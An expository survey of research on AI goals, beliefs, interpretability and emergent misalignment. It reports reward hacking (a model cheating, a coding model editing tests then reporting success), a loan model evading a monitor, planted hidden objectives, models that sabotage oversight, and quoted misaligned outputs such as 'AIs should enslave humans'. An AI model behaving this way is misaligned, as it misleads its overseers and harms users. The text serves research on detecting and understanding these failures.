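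They think goal realists picture an AI system as an engine with a slot for a goal, so that swapping the goal would immediately make the engine pursue the new one. They argue that training is unlikely to produce this, because an engine fully separate from its goal would have to learn and store information that is irrelevant to its present goal, in case another goal needed it. It would also miss shortcuts that work only for its current task. In practice, training one network for a whole task usually works better than assembling a system from reusable parts.

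Belrose and Pope then argue that an explicit objective inside a system might not describe what the system does. Their example is a planner for hospital operations. A language model writes $N$ possible plans, a second network estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner picks the one with the lowest estimate. If $N$ is small, the planner will choose one of the safer plans that the language model would normally write. If $N$ is enormous, it will find a plan that exploits a flaw in the second network, such as constantly cleaning the operating theatre and never performing the surgery. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling operations, because the second network learned from ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score. So "minimise the chance of a lawsuit" is a poor description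 of the system's behaviour, even though one of its components is built to do that.

This does show that we can't predict a system's behaviour from the label on one of its parts. But the second network's score, though flawed, still strongly affects which plan the system chooses. Someone who knew the score function and the language model's usual plans could predict the choice well, so the inner objective is irrelevant only if we take its label literally. Alice's poker program raised the same difficulty.

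Finally, reductionists have their own way to predict goals. Belrose and Pope say that training makes nearly all AI systems imitate some pattern of data, so if the data show behaviour that we would describe as pursuing a goal, the trained system will probably deserve the same description. They extend this to reinforcement learning. When the training includes a penalty for straying from the original policy $\pi_0$, the best new policy is

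$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model cheats on 1% of its attempts and otherwise fails honestly, that only cheating earns a reward of 1, and that $\beta$ is 0.2. Then the weight on cheating grows by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, and the model ends up cheating about 60% of the time. If it had never cheated, the reward would have had nothing to amplify. This fits *Countdown-Code*, where few models learned to cheat without first seeing examples of it.

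Training data often contain contradictory patterns, and Belrose and Pope admit it is an open question which ones will have more influence in new situations.

### Replies to goal reductionism

One critic in the discussion thought the reductionist view was probably mostly true of language models but false of humans. Training a network as a whole doesn't show that it has no separate machinery for goals, since evolution also shaped organisms end to end and they ended up with specialised parts. Someone who believes everything is ultimately physical can also identify goals with some internal mechanism instead of with behaviour. The critic added that psychologists gave up behaviourism for good reasons, which probably apply to language models too.

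One of the two defenders replied that the case for behaviourism is much stronger for AI, because the equations of reinforcement learning directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. That is true of the actions the model takes in training, but each update changes weights that the model also uses in situations outside training. The CoinRun agent's updates favoured moves that led to a coin, yet the trained agent ran past coins. To predict how a network will generalise, we need to know something about the network as well as the update equations.

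Another reply is that Belrose and Pope misread Dennett when they list him among philosophers who hold some form of goal reductionism. The objector points out that Dennett criticised behaviourism and expected a full explanation of beliefs and desires to refer to inner states. Belrose and Pope are partly right, because Dennett does tie belief to predictability. But he is a mild realist and wouldn't say that attributing a goal is just a way to sort behaviour.

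The most serious problem is that nobody can observe a system's behaviour in every possible scenario. Testers see a small sample, which leaves out situations they can't safely create or haven't thought of. Belrose and Pope say in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible scenario. This is plausible, because a difference in goals that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. But that scenario may be outside the sample, so an observer who infers a goal from the sample is guessing about behaviour in other scenarios, as a realist would be.

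Their answer to Fodor has the same weakness. They say that evolution and training only need to make a system behave well in all the scenarios it is likely to encounter, even if its inner goal isn't exactly right. The CoinRun agent met that standard as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level. Whether that standard is high enough depends on how well developers can foresee what a deployed system will encounter and how bad a single mistake would be.

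Goals can also matter when the whole policy is known, if the system might change. Suppose Sam eats salad at noon and crisps at midnight, and a friend helps him to act more consistently on what he wants. If he wants to be healthy, he will start to eat salad at midnight too, but if he wants exactly those foods at those times, he will carry on as before. A reductionist can count the friend's help as one more possible scenario, but the friend cannot predict from Sam's past meals which will happen.

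## Looking for goals and beliefs inside the network

Sam's friend could guess better if she could look inside his head and see whether something there still represented being healthy as a goal when he reached for the crisps at midnight. Nobody can check this in Sam, but researchers can look for such a state in a neural network.

If researchers found an internal state that carries the content of a goal or belief and drives behaviour accordingly, that state would be the circuit-level counterpart of that goal or belief. This would also give the kind of reason Shah asked for to trust an agent model in new situations, since the model should hold for as long as the state keeps driving behaviour in that way.

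### Content and attitude

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes the philosophical case for this search. Beliefs and desires are attitudes towards propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. Finding the active concepts in a network isn't enough to identify a proposition, because "kill" and "humans" can both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to find the system's attitude towards the proposition, because a system that represents a war starting may believe that one has started or may be trying to start one.

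In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem, asking how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants if we knew every physical fact about him. Donald Davidson's earlier version allowed only facts about behaviour, which can fit many different answers, as in the example of Sam's meals. Lewis admitted that his version wasn't a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a brain, but Chalmers points out that people can know nearly that much about an AI system.

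He would like researchers to build a "thought log", a program that takes the facts about a network's computation and lists its goals and judgments as it works. In his chess example, the log records that the player has the goal of winning, is 80% confident that a certain queen move will win, adopts that move as a goal, and makes it. A similar log for the test-editing model would show whether it was aiming to pass the tests or had mistaken one for a typo.

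Most philosophical theories say that what a belief is about depends on the information the internal state carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. A state carries information about cats if it tends to occur when cats are present. It has the right use if it makes the system act in ways appropriate to cats. Alice's poker program had a variable called "chance of winning". We can check whether its value rises when her cards are better, and whether raising it makes her call. Interpretability researchers do the same with networks when they look for activations that correlate with some feature of the input, and then change those activations to see what happens. Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and that use often leaves several interpretations open.

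He concedes that no broad and reliable technique exists yet, and that nobody has a complete theory of what gives mental states their content. He also accepts that belief and desire are crude everyday terms, as Churchland argued, and that researchers may need to replace them with more precise ones. So the case for looking inside doesn't assume that researchers will find exactly what folk psychology describes.

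### Swapping parts between runs

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide a formal test of whether a simple description matches what happens inside a network. The description is a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ with a few variables and rules, and the network is a low-level model $\mathcal{L}$. A translation $\tau$ turns the network's state into values of the high-level variables, and $\omega$ turns each change to the network into a change to the high-level model. The description is an exact abstraction if, for every permitted change $i$,

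$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

where the subscripts mean that we make the change and let the model run. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the simple model. Ordinary runs, with nothing changed, are a much weaker test.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a lamp at one end and is told either to fetch the lamp or to avoid it. The agent description has two variables, the robot's belief about where the lamp is and its goal, which together determine whether it goes towards the lamp or away from it.

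Two programs could control this robot. Program A stores the lamp's position as one number (+1 for right, −1 for left) and the instruction as another (+1 for fetch, −1 for avoid). It multiplies them and sends the robot right if the result is positive. Program B is a lookup table with four cells, one for each combination of lamp position and instruction. It sets the cell for the current combination to 1 and the others to 0, and the cell set to 1 determines the move.

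| Situation | Move | Program A's two numbers | Program B's four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp left, fetch | Left | −1, +1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Lamp right, fetch | Right | +1, +1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Lamp left, avoid | Right | −1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Lamp right, avoid | Left | +1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The programs behave identically in every situation. To tell them apart, we can run each one with the lamp on the right and an instruction to avoid it, then copy part of its internal state into a run with the lamp on the left and an instruction to fetch it. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. If we copy only the belief about where the lamp is, the agent description predicts that the robot will go right, because it now believes the lamp is there and still wants to fetch it.

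In Program A, copying the first number makes the product $(+1) \times (+1)$, and the robot goes right, as predicted. In Program B, only the first and last cells differ between the two runs, and both push the robot left. The robot never goes right, whichever cells we copy, so nothing in Program B plays the role of the belief.

Geiger and colleagues score a description by the share of swaps in which the network and the high-level model give the same output. There are 16 ways to pair a run with a run to copy from. Program A matches the agent description in all 16. If we treat all four of Program B's cells as its belief, copying them reproduces the other run's move. That move matches the agent description in 8 of the 16, no better than chance.

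Program B does contain information about the lamp. The sum of its second and fourth cells minus the sum of its first and third is +1 when the lamp is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. But if we change the cells just enough to flip the sign of this difference, from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, −½, ½), the votes for left still exceed the votes for right by one, so the robot still goes left. Someone who checked only for this information would have credited both programs with a belief.

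In real networks, a concept is usually spread over many neurons that also help to represent other things, so Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover changes to a pattern across neurons. Their high-level variables can also group together many low-level states when the differences between those states don't affect what happens next. They borrow the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that a target's crimson colour made the bird peck is misleading, because it would have pecked at scarlet too. Dennett's Martian similarly missed that the stockbroker could have placed the same order with different finger movements.

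A description can also be partly right. One of their examples is a rule that only adds multiples of ten. To apply it to any two whole numbers, we first round each down to the nearest ten. The result is ten lower than the true sum rounded down for 45% of pairs, so the average error is 4.5, but the error is zero if we test only multiples of ten. The score for an agent description also depends on which runs the researcher swaps, so a high score on everyday situations doesn't guarantee that the description will hold in a rare one.

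An exact match would amount to a bridge law for one network, tying "what the robot believes" to a particular number. However, someone has to propose which variables to look for before running the test.

### A direction for truth

For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet:

- Accuracy: it should be right about things that we would expect the system to know.
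- Coherence: it should fit with the system's other beliefs, so that the system doesn't treat both a statement and its denial as true.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects, from geography to chemistry.
- Use: it should help to determine what the system does.

None of these is enough alone. For example, many internal patterns would pass a coherence test by accident. Uniformity matters most for prediction, because a state that works the same way everywhere would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity comes in degrees, and that many accounts of belief require no internal representation.

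Most of the research uses *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A researcher gives a language model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false), and saves the activations from one layer. The probe is trained only on these activations and their labels. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the sentence as true if the total is high enough. If it classifies new sentences accurately, there is a direction in the activations that correlates with truth.

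Friedman and Duede recount how a prominent early probe for truth failed. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it didn't generalise to negated ones, such as "China is not bigger than the Vatican". Bürger and colleagues have since offered an explanation, finding that models represent truth along two directions, one general and one sensitive to whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

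Made-up numbers show how this could make a probe fail. Suppose a true statement scores +1 on the general direction and a false one −1. On the polarity-sensitive direction, true affirmative statements score +2 and false ones −2, and the signs are reversed for negated statements. The two scores always have the same sign for affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those will use both, weighting each in proportion to how strongly it varies. Its total is the general score plus twice the polarity-sensitive score.

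| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +2 | +5 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| True, negated | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| False, negated | −1 | +2 | +3 |

The probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated statement wrong. If its training had included both kinds, it could have learned to use the general direction alone. The CoinRun agent went wrong in much the same way, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

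According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues argue that the general direction carries over to new statements and unfamiliar topics. Marks and Tegmark reported that in large enough models a direction for truth carries over between sets of statements, and that changing activations along it can make a model treat a false statement as true. That supports accuracy and uniformity, and is some evidence of use. But Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think it remains open whether models systematically tag statements as true or false and rely on the tag when generating text.

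A probe may also have found a property that only resembles truth. Friedman and Duede suggest "widely believed by experts" or "reasonable", which would give most collections of statements nearly the same labels as truth would. The difference would matter if someone used the probe as a lie detector on a model that disagreed with the experts.

Researchers have also tried to change a single belief. Chalmers describes an experiment on a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave this answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. Activations in a middle layer were especially important. When the researchers altered that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome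 has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited state is therefore used in some of the ways a belief would be, but it isn't very coherent. Saying that the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome correctly predicts its travel advice but not its answer to the reversed question.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The clearest case of a network that keeps track of a situation comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to continue the lists with moves that were nearly always legal. Probes could then predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

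Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that the activations might store only the list of moves, and that the probe might have learned enough about Othello to compute the board from that list. Li and colleagues addressed this by changing the activations so that a square read as white instead of black. The network's next moves then suited the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which makes it hard to argue that the network was relying on memorised games from its training. A version of Othello-GPT trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves also played those games as well as usual.

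Li and colleagues needed a relatively complex probe to read the colours of the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later got good results with linear probes by testing whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then +1 means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's, so a linear probe that treats +1 as black will always be right on Black's turns and always wrong on White's.

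Someone who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the network had no model of the board. Friedman and Duede see this as a warning that researchers tend to find their own concepts, not the network's. That is fair, but the example also shows that researchers can sometimes find out which concept fits better. They can compare two candidate concepts by swapping activations between runs, provided that someone has thought of both. With the test-editing model, they would have to think of "wants the tests to pass" and "wants the user to believe that they pass" as separate candidates, and then find runs in which one holds without the other.

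Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that some of Othello-GPT's skill comes from a patchwork of rules of thumb that work alongside its model of the board.

### Plans and planted goals

Researchers have found less evidence of goals than of beliefs, but they have found a short-range plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a model with simpler components that imitate them, then follows which internal features affect which others. One poem's first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for the word "rabbit" were already active, and the line it wrote led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they replaced "rabbit" with "green",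 it ended in "green".

This comes close to what we would call an intention at the agent level. The state represents an outcome several words away, and changing it changes the steps that lead there. Philosophers usually expect an intention to also involve commitment. Friedman and Duede discuss an analysis by Williams, who points out that rhymes the model doesn't choose still influence the line, which seems unlike commitment. They reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a good fallback open. Either way, the plan lasts for one line of verse, and a goal that steers an agent through hours of work may look different inside the network.

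Researchers can plant a longer-lasting goal in a model to test whether anyone would find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks, and it also exploited others it had only read about. A single objective, pleasing the reward model, explains this better than a set of separate habits.

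Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. The successful methods included breaking the activations down into readable features, provoking revealing behaviour and searching the training data. Because the successful teams had the data as well as the weights, the result is stronger evidence that access helps in general than that researchers can read goals off activations.

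Chalmers complains that a probe needs separate training for each proposition, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. One partial remedy uses separate probes for names and countries and another to match them, which yields statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". Goldstein and Levinstein describe a newer method that goes further, using "activation oracles", language models that take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. In work from 2026, these oracles answered kinds of questions well outside their training and uncovered misalignment that fine-tuning had introduced into a model. Their answers still have to be checked, which is easiest when the researchers planted the goal themselves.

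### Behaviour in many settings

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that examining a language model's internals is likely to settle more than observing its behaviour, at least for those who think beliefs are inner states. People have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about each other, but they have "perfect internal access" to the models. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence is strong that the models have internal representations, but inconclusive on whether they have the stable tendencies to act that beliefs and desires require.

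The main threat they see is the sensitivity to wording that also unsettled the rankings of models' preferences. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that a chatbot playing chess wants to win and the same chatbot writing a poem has no interest in chess. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the outputs. Under the second reply, what a chatbot does in one conversation is evidence about its goals in the next, but under the first it may not be.

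Friedman and Duede doubt that internal access is enough, and argue that researchers should start with behaviour in many contexts. Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for some purpose. A defence lawyer may act throughout a trial as if her client were innocent without believing it. Her acceptance affects what she says, fits with the rest of her case, and can extend to many topics, so it would pass much the same tests as a belief. To tell them apart, we would have to change the situation. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance varies with what the person is trying to do. Friedman and Duede don't see how a probe trained on labelled sentences could detect this difference.

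They also point to useful predictions that didn't require looking for inner states. In one study, language models' made-up statements read more like stories than their accurate ones, so a sudden increase in storytelling is a reason to check the facts. In another, researchers asked models whether single-use plastics should be banned, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about such questions, both their answers and their choices often shifted. Anyone who relies on a model during a long conversation can use that result, whether or not the model has beliefs.

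Friedman and Duede concede that mechanistic interpretability may produce important results, though not the largest part of the explanation. They also concede that a finding about behaviour in one context may not hold in another, and they welcome the caution this requires. But a method limited to tested contexts is little help in predicting behaviour in untested ones, which is the best reason to look inside the network. Findings from inside don't automatically carry over to new contexts either. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probe trained on affirmative statements failed when they varied the sentences, much as Friedman and Duede would recommend doing.

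### Two unknowns at once

A detector that warned when a model was deceiving people would be one of the most valuable results of this research. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers can't yet show that such a detector works, because they lack test examples that people can confidently label as honest or deceptive. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, so every label depends on a claim about what the model believes and wants.

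We can usually work out a system's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Animals want to feed, flee, fight and mate, so we can often infer what an animal believes from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and many combinations fit the same action. Conversation makes this harder, because a chatbot's statements are also its actions. When a person says one thing and does another, we can judge by what they did, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two conflicting statements to compare.

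Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to assess loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have developed a reflex to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, given how narrow the training was, but say that someone would have to investigate.

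Role-play causes another problem. In one prompt, the honesty test MASK tells a model that it is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK counts this as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI researcher, which it seldom did for prompts collected from real users.

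Sometimes a prompt seems to change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. The effect was much weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, and after most of the MASK prompts, Gemini called itself Gemini again as soon as they said it could stop role-playing. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a researcher who called it a lie would be training or testing a lie detector on mislabelled data.

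They consider several ways round this. Models that carry out complicated deceptions today generally write out their reasoning first, so researchers can use that reasoning to label examples. But a detector tested only on those examples might be recognising talk of deception, and would miss a model that deceived without writing it down. Researchers can also plant a false belief, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did with their documents about reward models. This doesn't always work, especially when the belief is implausible, and checking whether it worked raises the original problem again.

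Smith and colleagues think these difficulties could be overcome. They value the existing tests and accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but they argue that nobody could currently tell. They are more hopeful about testing agents that do real tasks, because such an agent's actions can contradict its words. One example is the coding model that edits a test and then reports success, although they suspect that such behaviour is usually closer to a learned reflex than to a plan to mislead.

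Even with correct labels, a detector might not work, because there may be no common internal state for it to find. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers, like a much larger Program B. Some of its answers might look like strategic deception, but examining how those are stored would not help anyone predict the others. Their more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. The program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because each one may result from a new search through possible moves. An opponent who expects discovered attacks would still predict its play well, even though a probe trained to detect this tendency might find nothing.

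## Predicting what new training will do to a model

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a task or a style. They would like to know in advance how the model will then behave, including on subjects the new examples don't cover. In 2025, researchers reported two fine-tuning results that surprised much of the field.

### Insecure code

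In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers. Each answer consisted only of code with a security vulnerability, such as a function that copies a file and then lets every user of the computer change the copy. None of the answers mentioned the flaw.

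The model learned to write insecure code, which it did for more than 80% of new requests. Its answers to unrelated questions also changed. When a user asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested looking for expired medicines that might make them woozy. Across eight such questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, while weaker models hardly changed. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

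In control experiments, fine-tuning on similar tasks with secure answers did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with vulnerabilities, for example for educational purposes. That model didn't become broadly misaligned either, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause.

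An observer using an agent model would probably have treated GPT-4o as a helpful assistant learning an odd new job, and predicted insecure code and little else. Betley and colleagues had expected the same. At the training level, the update rule implies that insecure code will become more probable, but nobody had a theory for predicting what GPT-4o would learn to do with questions about boredom. At the circuit level, an observer would have needed to know which internal features the examples would strengthen, and researchers looked for those only afterwards. Betley and colleagues write that the result surprised even researchers in the field. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found it by accident.

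### The kind of character who writes this

Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples. Writing code with a vulnerability for a student who asked for it is helpful, but slipping the same vulnerability into a stranger's code without saying so is careless or malicious.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, puts this idea in a more general form. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict human-written text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. It compares the underlying network to an actor or an author, and the chatbot to one of its characters. On this view, an agent model describes the character, and fine-tuning supplies evidence about which character the network should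 play.

Some invented numbers illustrate why this account fits the control in which users request insecure code. Suppose the network starts by giving a weight of 98.9% to a helpful assistant, 1% to a careless programmer and 0.1% to a malicious one. When a user asks for ordinary code, these characters write insecure code 1%, 30% and 90% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the weights by these rates. After one example, the helpful assistant still has 72% of the total. After three, the malicious programmer has 73%, and after five it has 96%. But if the user asks for insecure code, all three characters will write it about equally often, so the examples barely change the weights.

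Gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation, but the account explains why the request matters, which an account of the code alone can't. It also gives reason to expect a similar effect from training on bad medical advice, since such advice implies a bad adviser. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and got harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time.

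Other details fit the idea of a malicious character less well. Models that had learned to write insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, which a malicious character would presumably help with. Models that had learned to accept harmful requests helped with those but did not turn harmful elsewhere. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so "it wants to harm people" would be a poor agent model. The format of the question also matters more than it should if a character were producing the answers. Asking for answers as Python code made harmful answers more common, even in models that had shown no effect on the original questions.

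A simpler explanation, that fine-tuning wears away the model's safety training, can't fully account for the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) says in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment", but Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had not been trained to be an assistant. That model answered everything with code, so they embedded the questions in a programming task and discarded answers that were only insecure code. Among the remaining answers, the model gave harmful ones at a high rate if it had learned from insecure code, but not if it had learned from secure code.

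### Features for bad characters

If fine-tuning selects a character, something inside the network should change accordingly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this change in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first widened the set of cases by having GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any area made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did not make it misaligned.

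Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and rewarded it for bad advice or insecure code. A reward carries much less information than thousands of written examples, but the model still became broadly misaligned. They suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

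To find such a representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a small number of active features from a very large set, in this case 2.1 million. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's original training text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation rose most when GPT-4o became misaligned, then added each one to the original model's activations to see which caused harmful answers. Ten had strong effects. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

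Changing the feature changes the behaviour in both directions, which is good evidence that something like a character has a counterpart inside the network. The name "toxic persona" is an interpretation based on the text that most activates the feature. The experiments show that the feature affects harmful answers, but not that it carries a character's goals or beliefs.

The feature's activation also sometimes rose during training before Wang and colleagues' tests of the model's answers showed any misalignment. Such an early warning is less useful than a prediction made before training, but it could let a developer stop training in time.

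In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers harmful. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from the original training text. It also supports Marks, Lindsey and Olah's advice that developers add good examples of AI characters to that text.

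*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether the effect depends on the persona pattern. After two passes through the training data, 25.3% of answers were broadly misaligned with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.024% for a version that held out the persona pattern. With extreme-sports advice as the training data, the figures were 25.9% and zero. The low rates could instead mean that the edited training didn't teach the model anything. The paper argues against this because a badly trained model would be incoherent or would turn misaligned late, and this one did neither. But in the extreme-sports version, the model didn't show the narrow habit in any of the five answers that tested it, so it may not have learned from that data.

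### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

The persona account doesn't explain why gradient descent produces broad misalignment when a model could fit the examples by learning only to write insecure code. Li, Dai and colleagues cite Soligo, Turner and colleagues as arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the task.

A model with two adjustable weights shows how this could happen. Let $g$ control a general pattern that makes answers on every subject harmful, and let $n$ control a narrow one that affects only medical answers. Suppose that the general pattern is already well developed in the network, so that a change in $g$ has three times the effect of the same change in $n$. The badness of the medical advice is then

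$$z = 3g + n$$

Suppose a model's badness on medical questions is $z = 3g + n$, where $g$ is the weight on a general pattern and $n$ the weight on a pattern specific to medicine. Both weights start at zero, and the training data contain only bad medical advice. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on $z$, so $g$ grows three times as fast as $n$. When $z$ reaches 10, $g$ is 3 and $n$ is 1. Only the general pattern applies to legal questions, so badness there is $3g = 9$. The model has become almost as bad at law as at medicine without any legal examples.

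The narrow solution, with $g = 0$ and $n = 10$, fits the medical data equally well, but it requires a change in the weights about three times as large. It would also be less stable, because many training methods slightly penalise large weights, and under that penalty further training on the medical data would move the model towards the broad solution.

The result depends on how strong the general pattern was to begin with. If $g$ had only a third of the effect of $n$, the same training would leave the legal answers with a badness of 1. So "the general solution is easier" is a claim about what a particular network has already learned, not a law about all networks. Checking it requires circuit-level measurements like those Wang and colleagues made.

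The same arithmetic suggests that adding good legal answers to the training data would help, because they would push $g$ back down and leave $n$ to fit the rest of the data. Betley and colleagues note that, in Wang and colleagues' experiments on mixed data, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. By contrast, the arithmetic model in *Countdown-Code* learned to cheat when only 1.2% of its training examples showed cheating, although reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating.

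Wang and colleagues also found that about 200 benign examples were enough to restore a model that had learned insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found the same rapid recovery, but most of it came from a difference in the length of the training answers. When the answers were of similar length, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is real but more brittle than earlier work implied.

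Wang and colleagues also studied coding models like the one that edits tests. Models that had learned to exploit the rewards on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but they became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. Betley and colleagues cite another study in which reward hacking did cause emergent misalignment. How much learning to cheat changes a model's other behaviour seems to depend on details that nobody can yet specify in advance.

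### Forecasts from the base model

Li, Dai and colleagues wanted to predict which questions would draw harmful answers before any fine-tuning took place. They took the activations that the original model produced for the training prompts and averaged them to get a centre, $\mu$. For a new question with activations $h$, they calculated its distance from that centre,

$$d = 1 - \cos(h, \mu)$$

which is zero if $h$ and $\mu$ point in the same direction. Then they fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset and 822 prompts, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance put the questions in exactly the right order. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

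This is a real forecast, since only the choice of layer was fitted to the fine-tuned model's answers. But the measurement makes the forecast look stronger than it otherwise would, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. They found similar results in many other layers. The distance ranks questions within one model, so it doesn't predict how misaligned that model will be overall, or whether a new dataset will cause the problem at all.

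They use these results to argue against the persona account. On that account, a character should be equally bad whether it gives medical advice in a chat or writes it as a function in a program. But when they rewrote datasets in code format and kept the content, broad misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also prompted models to act evil without any fine-tuning. On average, the harmfulness of those models' answers had almost no relation to distance, but the relation varied a lot, and in one model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, it was about as strong as after fine-tuning.

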